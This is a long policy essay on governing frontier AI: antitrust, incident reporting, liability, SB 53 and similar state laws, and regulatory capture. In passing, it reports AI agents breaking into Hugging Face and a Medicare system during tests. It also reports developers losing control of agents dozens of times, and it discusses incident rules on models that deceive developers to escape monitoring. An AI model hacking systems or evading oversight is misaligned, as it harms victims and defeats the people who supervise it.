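This second option protects companies from a government that wants to punish a political enemy, but it leaves the decisive judgement to the evaluator. If a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists disagreed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would partly address this by giving the government an emergency power for imminent threats that existing standards do not cover, with prompt review by a judge.

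Google's paper offers the least on this task. Even the reports of its procedural audits would go to the FARO confidentially, after the company had a chance to fix any problems. Hassabis went somewhat further in July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, he wants companies to submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. That condition could keep a model off the market if the body were allowed to fail it.

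### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits an industry body's ability to stop releases. Suppose three developers agreed to postpone their next models by six months. Customers would keep paying the same subscription for older products, and no participant could gain by releasing early. A court might treat this as an ordinary cartel that restricts output. Agreeing on how to test a model for biological risks is legally much safer, because each company still decides when to release its own model.

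Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between developers to slow down because the AI race is dangerous would rest on a similar claim.

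Developers that work together run a real risk of being sued. In September, an antitrust case centred on subscribers' interests alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The allegation is not proof, but even an unsuccessful case can make companies' lawyers wary of joint meetings.

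AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

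For most safety work, the companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A federal statute also treats standards bodies more leniently if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A Standards Authority controlled by three companies might not qualify, so the companies have a practical reason to admit smaller rivals and critics.

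Companies do have a case for legal help with an agreement to delay releases. OpenAI wants "legal certainty" for sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents, which is much narrower than permission to slow down together. The simplest way to permit a slowdown would be for a public authority to order it. Each company would then be obeying the law instead of a private agreement, and the order could also cover companies that refused to join.

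### Binding firms that did not sign

Developers can put pressure on outsiders through their contracts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power, could refuse customers who train dangerous models without safeguards. An industry body can also make membership more valuable, much as chemical manufacturers did for distributors. But a company with its own data centre and willing customers can ignore both.

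The Standards Authority's first round of assessments would reportedly leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would also write the benchmarks used to decide which models are capable enough. Some in the industry fear that open-weight developers would then face rules they had no part in making. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

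A law can cover everyone who sells in a country, but lawmakers must decide which developers are dangerous enough to cover. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt, however capable its model. These financial thresholds spare small firms, but they would also exempt a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and later replace it with a capability test.

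Government purchasing rules can reach some firms that a voluntary code cannot. OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign developer that wanted federal customers would then have to submit its model for evaluation, and no inspector would need to visit its offices. The ban would not affect a developer that sells only to private customers or gives its model away.

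Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A voluntary rule can bind the original developer before it publishes the weights. It can also bind platforms such as Hugging Face, which could remove altered copies that lack safeguards, and cloud companies, which could refuse to run them.

Public authority helps less with open-weight models than with other models. A government can forbid companies in its territory to publish or host a dangerous model, and it can prosecute people who commit crimes with one. But these legal powers matter most before publication, and they matter less if a developer in another country publishes a similar model.

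### Investigating accidents across companies

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered before the reactor was damaged. Eighteen months later almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island. Nobody had taught the operators there the lesson from Ohio, and part of the reactor core melted.

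A developer cannot tell from its own logs whether a competitor has just had the same near miss. An industry body can collect reports from its members and warn the others, which became one of the nuclear institute's main jobs. Companies may also tell this body more if it promises to keep their names out of its reports. The Standards Authority's planned rules for incident reports would help if members report honestly.

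An investigator needs the power to compel cooperation, even from honest companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, at least two companies held the evidence. After a worse attack, it might be spread across several developers, a cloud provider and dozens of victims, any of whom could fear being sued. A public investigator can order all of them to preserve their logs, and it can question employees under oath and publish its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for plane crashes. It cannot punish anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of damages lawsuits, so its investigators can concentrate on the cause.

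None of the three developers' plans gives a comparable role to an independent investigator. The plans concentrate on reporting, and their definitions miss some incidents. Anthropic's plan would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Medicare breach in Australia probably fits none of these. OpenAI's minimum list of reportable incidents covers those with deployed models, but OpenAI found that breach while reviewing test and training runs.

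A broader definition would produce more reports, many of them trivial. But the Davis-Besse incident harmed nobody, and it was the nuclear industry's most useful warning. A public investigator should therefore be able to open a case that does not meet the legal definition, particularly when several companies report similar failures.

### Compensating victims

A developer can pay the people its model harms, promise to cover its business customers' losses, or buy insurance. An industry body could set up a fund so that victims do not have to wait for years of litigation. Companies have to agree to all of this, and they are least likely to agree when the damage is large or their responsibility is unclear. Victims then need a court that can decide who was responsible and seize the money owed.

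Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for broad legal immunity. With such immunity, a developer that followed a weak rule could harm people without having to compensate them.

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. The nuclear industry's insurer did so using the institute's grades. Insurance works best when losses are fairly frequent and independent, as with car crashes. But AI insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a premium, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

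Developers also cannot insure the largest losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 trillion disaster, and that all available insurers together could pay $100 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but a fair premium for the insured part is only $100 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year but cut the premium by $50 million. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, a developer that considered only its premium would refuse to buy it.

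Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each American reactor must carry about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each utility therefore has a financial interest in the safety of other utilities' plants, which made it easier for the nuclear institute to apply pressure.

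AI developers could copy the shared fund, which would give them a similar reason to watch one another. A voluntary version would tend to lose its safest members, who would not want to pay for careless ones, and the most reckless company might never join. The nuclear fund works because the law makes every reactor owner take part. That law also limits the industry's total liability, so victims of a disaster that exceeded the limit would depend on Congress for the rest. Lawmakers copying the fund for AI would have to decide whether developers deserved the same limit.

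### Coordinating across borders

A developer can apply the same safeguards in every country and warn any government whose systems its models have attacked. An industry body can admit foreign members and give them common tests. Governments still have to agree on whose findings to accept, how to share classified intelligence and what to do about a company outside their jurisdiction.

The Medicare breach shows why national reporting rules are not enough. Even if Anthropic's proposed law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have reported it to an American agency. The proposal would have that agency share reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but it does not require anyone to tell the foreign country whose website the model broke into.

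CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes overlapping international projects by the G7, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations as a "cacophony". Google suggests that foreign governments automatically accept models that its FARO has verified. That would spare developers repeated tests, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. A developer's home government may also want to keep some of the most important findings secret.

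The Paris Call of 9 November is the closest governments and developers have come to a joint commitment. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, while earlier reports gave six governments and ten companies. The signers agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

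The signers were much more cautious about tasks that need legal power. On serious incidents, they recognised the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments recognised the need for clearer legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders, but created no court or fund. Developers acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but did not agree on what to do about it.

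The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic joined. The signers can compare test results and warn one another about attacks, but the countries where most of the leading developers work have accepted none of the obligations. A European government that discovered a dangerous model in California or Hangzhou would have to ask for help.

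Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has suggested areas for coordination with China, including a treaty to slow the use of AI to build better AI, similar to the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Developers could help design such a treaty because they know what an inspector would have to measure, but they could not sign it for their countries. No Chinese company would open its data centres to inspectors from an American trade association.

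## Does law built on companies' own frameworks work better?

A law can require a company to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, rather than tell the company which precautions to take. California has had such a law for frontier AI since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones that apply from 2027. These laws make it riskier for a developer to break its promises, and they give officials and employees new ways to learn about some dangers. But each developer still decides how much to promise. Evidence from factories suggests that compulsory planning can reduce harm for some years, although harm in factories was much easier to measure than harm from AI.

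### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, takes its "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), AI changes so fast that governments risk getting detailed rules wrong if they write them now and acting too late if they wait. California therefore lets developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own precautions. In return, they must disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules later.

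The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it can miss very capable models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53's rules on releases and incidents would not apply to those models. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

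A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessors and internal use, but the company only has to describe its approach to each. It could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any.

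A company can change its framework without permission, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can include all this in an ordinary system card. The company sends a separate summary of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot see it.

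The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines an incident even more narrowly than Anthropic's federal proposal does. Under both, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, but the law also applies this condition to the theft of a model's weights. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside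 a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only the part of the law about deception could have covered it. OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether that part applied. The deadline also runs from the day of discovery, so the law would not have shortened the first and longer of the two delays in the Medicare case.

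SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Such a channel might have taken the two OpenAI employees' warnings to the board as well as to executives. An engineer whose job does not include safety would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

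Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Penalties for several violations could add up, but they are still small compared with the value of an early release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough". Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, but they consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

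### The incentive to promise little

The first public dispute over SB 53 began a few weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

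*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

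A year earlier, this argument would have been about a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, breaking such a promise can have legal consequences, which is an improvement, but the law also gives companies a reason to write weaker promises. A company that commits in its framework to red-teaming every model for two weeks breaks the law if it stops after 13 days, but if it commits only to red-teaming "as appropriate", almost nothing it does will be a violation. The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

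Many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 gave them legal force, and there is no clear evidence yet that the law made them vaguer. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it cited its rivals as the reason. Its lawyers would still have had a new argument for dropping the promise, because a company that promises to pause and then doesn't could now face a penalty.

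But companies face some pressure not to weaken their frameworks, because they have to publish their reasons for doing so, which journalists and competitors can then criticise. Regulators could also set minimum contents for every framework, such as a numerical limit, a test and a deadline for each danger, while letting each company choose the figures. That would make promises easier to check, but it wouldn't settle how cautious they should be.

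### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after complaining that the original bill was not specific enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two important differences: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That office could require more specific frameworks. According to a bill summary by BillTrack50, developers will also fund the office, which may give it a steadier income than a yearly budget would.

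Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting a process to showing that it works as intended. But the audit still mainly checks process. The invented company that asked its model 200 textbook questions about biological weapons would pass if its framework required nothing more. It would also choose its own auditor.

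The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and send their framework and a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

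The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can demand documents, test models and, if necessary, order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. SB 53 gives no official a comparable power.

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
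| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | First duties start on 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits a year later | Duties apply since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, fines became possible in August 2026. |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who checks compliance? | The attorney general, without routine inspections | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly outside auditor and the attorney general | The AI Office |
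| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the reporting deadline from Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's maximum penalty is less certain because BillTrack50's summary lists $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists $1 million.

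The European fine is much larger than any of the American ones. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, which could exceed the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard, because developers will not make a separate model for each state. Such a standard could cover companies that never signed a voluntary pledge. But a developer can meet all three laws as easily with a single weak framework as with a strong one.

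### Enforcement so far

The two main lawsuits over the summer's attacks appear to rest mostly on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. The second allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, and SB 53 could still become part of the case because California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other laws.

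The older laws have a practical advantage. SB 53 lets the attorney general collect a penalty when a company violates its framework, but Bonta also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. The nuisance claim also does not depend on what OpenAI promised, which matters because a company could fully follow a weak framework and still endanger the public.

The case has already produced information missing from OpenAI's voluntary reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, it had publicly reported 19 incidents. The two figures may count different things, but the comparison suggests that a legal investigation can reveal how much a developer has left out. Legal investigations also have limits. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog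 posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from endangering the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. SB 53 would be a poor basis for this suit because private groups cannot sue for its penalties, and because it requires a large developer to have a plan without requiring the plan to be good enough.

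Federal officials are also using an older law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so even without an AI law it could pursue a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use. Before SB 53, a company could reduce that risk by publishing nothing. Now a large developer in California has to publish a framework, which investigators can compare with its conduct.

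### Compulsory plans in other industries

Lawyers call this approach management-based regulation. Clark and Hadfield describe it as making firms evaluate the risks of their business and plan how to manage them, with penalties for firms that have no plan or don't follow the one they have. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares it with two older approaches. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter for every chimney, or it can require a result, such as a maximum amount of soot, and let the firm choose how to achieve it.

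Requiring a particular technology works best when firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and requiring a particular result works best when inspectors can measure it cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring firms to plan is most useful when neither condition holds. One of their examples is food safety, where factories make very different products and inspectors cannot test every meal for bacteria. Frontier AI seems to fit as well, because developers train their models in different ways and nobody can measure how close a model came to causing a catastrophe.

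The approach still requires a regulator that can tell a serious plan from a superficial one. Firms also need a reason to carry out their plans well, because following a procedure is easier than finding out whether it works.

The best-known test of such laws concerns toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to examine their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant had to identify ways to use less, but it did not have to adopt them. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used the federal Toxics Release Inventory to compare how pollution changed at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws.

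Releases fell by about 30% more at the plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to change their production methods to create less pollution in the first place. But the effect was detectable for only about six years after a state adopted its law. Most likely, planning led managers to find cheap improvements they had overlooked, and these eventually ran out. States that pass such laws may also put pressure on polluters in other ways, and the comparison could only partly account for that.

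This is a better result than researchers found for Responsible Care using the same register, though the comparison is rough because the plants and methods differed. Still, it suggests that a legal duty to plan can achieve something a trade association's code did not, even when the firm writes the plan.

AI developers may gain less from compulsory planning than factories did. The largest developers had written frameworks before SB 53, so they had already found some of the easy improvements, and the law may do more for developers that had no framework. Factories could often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, whereas a longer safety test usually costs money and delays a product. Above all, neighbours and researchers could look up each factory's releases every year, but SB 53's incident reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymous totals. Outsiders will therefore struggle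 to tell whether a company with a better framework has fewer accidents.

### Licensed private overseers

Governments that lack the staff to judge frameworks could license private organisations to do it. In Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the government sets the results companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Each company must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which designs its own methods for achieving those results. Private regulators compete for customers, but the government supervises them and can act against any that fail.

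Under a system of private regulators, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, which they don't do under SB 53 or the White House accord. A private regulator could hire engineers at market salaries and change its methods quickly, so it might keep up with AI better than a public agency.

A company would still choose and pay its overseer, as clothing factories do. Clark and Hadfield discuss two failures of this kind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Clark and Hadfield find private checks on medical devices and British legal services more encouraging. The government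 can judge an overseer by its customers' results if accidents are common enough to count, but it can't wait for several catastrophes to find out which overseer was careless.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of oversight. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, would have private bodies, authorised by the government, certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages. The developer would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

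Ball would regulate the whole company instead of individual models, partly because model-based definitions go out of date. For example, several computing thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, although these were clearly at the frontier. Several private bodies would compete, and the proposal includes safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to do so.

The liability protection would weaken developers' financial incentive to prevent misuse. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages because criminals misuse its model. A better filter would cost $3 million and halve those damages, so buying it would leave the developer $2 million better off. Once certification frees the developer from the damages, the filter saves it nothing, and it will buy the filter only if its certifying body requires it. If another body offers the same legal protection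 without requiring the filter, the developer has a reason to switch, and the government has to notice that the second body's requirements are weaker.

How much the public gives up depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers responsible for criminals' use of their models. If courts would rarely do so, victims lose little, but few developers will join because the protection is worth little to them. If courts would often do so, many developers will join, and victims will lose their best chance of compensation, since the criminal may have no money. A compromise would be to cap damages or to make certified developers pay into a fund for victims.

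The protection in Ball's plan would not cover every AI incident in 2026. OpenAI could still have been sued over its own agents' attack on Hugging Face during a test, because no customer was involved.

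## When does self-governance turn into capture?

A law built on companies' own safety frameworks gives those companies early influence over what the law will require. This influence can be useful, because developers know things that lawmakers don't. It becomes capture when an industry steers oversight toward its own interest and away from the public's. AI developers have worked hard to influence public rules and have sometimes got what they asked for, but the public evidence does not prove capture in any of the main cases. In the most important case, a federal framework for testing new models, the government has kept the evidence secret.

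### What someone has to prove

The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of capture in 1971. According to the summary in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new competitors out. Later researchers widened the idea to cover firms that get rules weakened.

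Lax enforcement can be a sign of capture too. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. According to Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026), investigators found that the agency overseeing offshore drilling had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and rubber-stamped inspection reports.

Few cases are that plain. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in the *Introduction* to their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that people often blame capture when regulation disappoints them. They set a stricter standard, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. It requires evidence of three things:

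1. There is a public interest that the regulation ought to serve.
2. The regulation, or the way officials apply it, has repeatedly moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. The industry intended this and took action that caused it.

A bad rule alone doesn't prove capture. If lawmakers reject safety tests because they fear falling behind China, and no company persuaded them, they may have made a mistake, but that isn't capture. Lobbying alone doesn't prove it either, since a company can lobby and lose, or lobby for something that helps the public.

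The public interest in AI is hard to define. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, including innovation, privacy and fairness. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could look for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed. That works fairly well in California or the European Union, which have laws on frontier AI. Congress has passed no comparable law, so researchers have no federal statute to compare with what officials do.

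### Five routes to capture

Voluntary rules can become an argument against legislation. After a company publishes a safety framework, its lobbyists might tell legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem, and the legislators might then move on to other issues. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. But the 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation arrived, so a company that cited them as a reason not to regulate would be acting against their purpose.

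Companies can also get lawmakers to base a standard on what the leading firms already do. Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million a year on safety tests and a smaller rival spends $30 million. A law requiring $100 million of tests would cost the leader nothing extra and the rival $70 million, while a law requiring $200 million would cost the leader another $100 million. The leader has good reason to support the first law and oppose the second. The public may still gain from the first law, because the rival has to test more. It would be capture if the second law would serve the public better and the leader's lobbying got the first passed instead.

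*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack technical knowledge turn to the dominant technology companies for it, and points out that these companies are not disinterested. A company can mislead officials without lying, by sharing its best examples and withholding the rest. It can also steer the argument towards technical details that only its own staff understand. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

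Movement of staff between government and industry can also lead to capture. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may avoid annoying it, and a former official knows whom to lobby in government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticized the technology industry, became involved with the French developer Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

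People who write policy proposals change jobs too. In April 2025, Ball published his plan to protect certified developers from some lawsuits, and he now works at OpenAI. A company may hire people because it likes views they already hold, so a later hire isn't evidence that it paid for those views. But readers should know about such a move, because the hope of a job can influence an author before any company makes an offer.

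The last route to capture is the one Stigler described, in which large firms support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This concern dominates public argument about AI, where opponents of regulation often accuse the leading developers of trying to shut out competitors. Experts seem less worried about it. It came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, and one economist thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

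### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States, Britain and the EU. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often.

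| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research or supplying the computers it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
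| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Most worried that the United States might end up with weak rules or none, rather than the strict licensing in Stigler's model.

These counts show which channels experts considered important, but not how often companies succeeded in using them. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before California passed SB 53 and before the federal government began reviewing models under the Trump administration's 2026 order. Still, the experts' concern about advocacy fits the lobbying records. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

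In a newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed and call capture an emergency. They sorted the ways companies can influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But they state that they did not try to measure how much capture there is, and their list includes companies' disputed readings of copyright and privacy law. A company that breaks a law, or interprets it too much in its own favor, may do serious harm without having changed the law or influenced the officials who enforce it.

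### The federal framework that stayed secret

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which the government can review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review period, but Trump cancelled a planned signing because he feared the order would slow American AI. Officials had until 1 August to write a framework for the reviews.

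Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino (2026) cites in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Their one publicly known request was that developers remain free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

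On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. Semafor wrote on the day of the meeting that the leading labs had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the three labs had seen only the earlier draft.

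According to an August report, also titled *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

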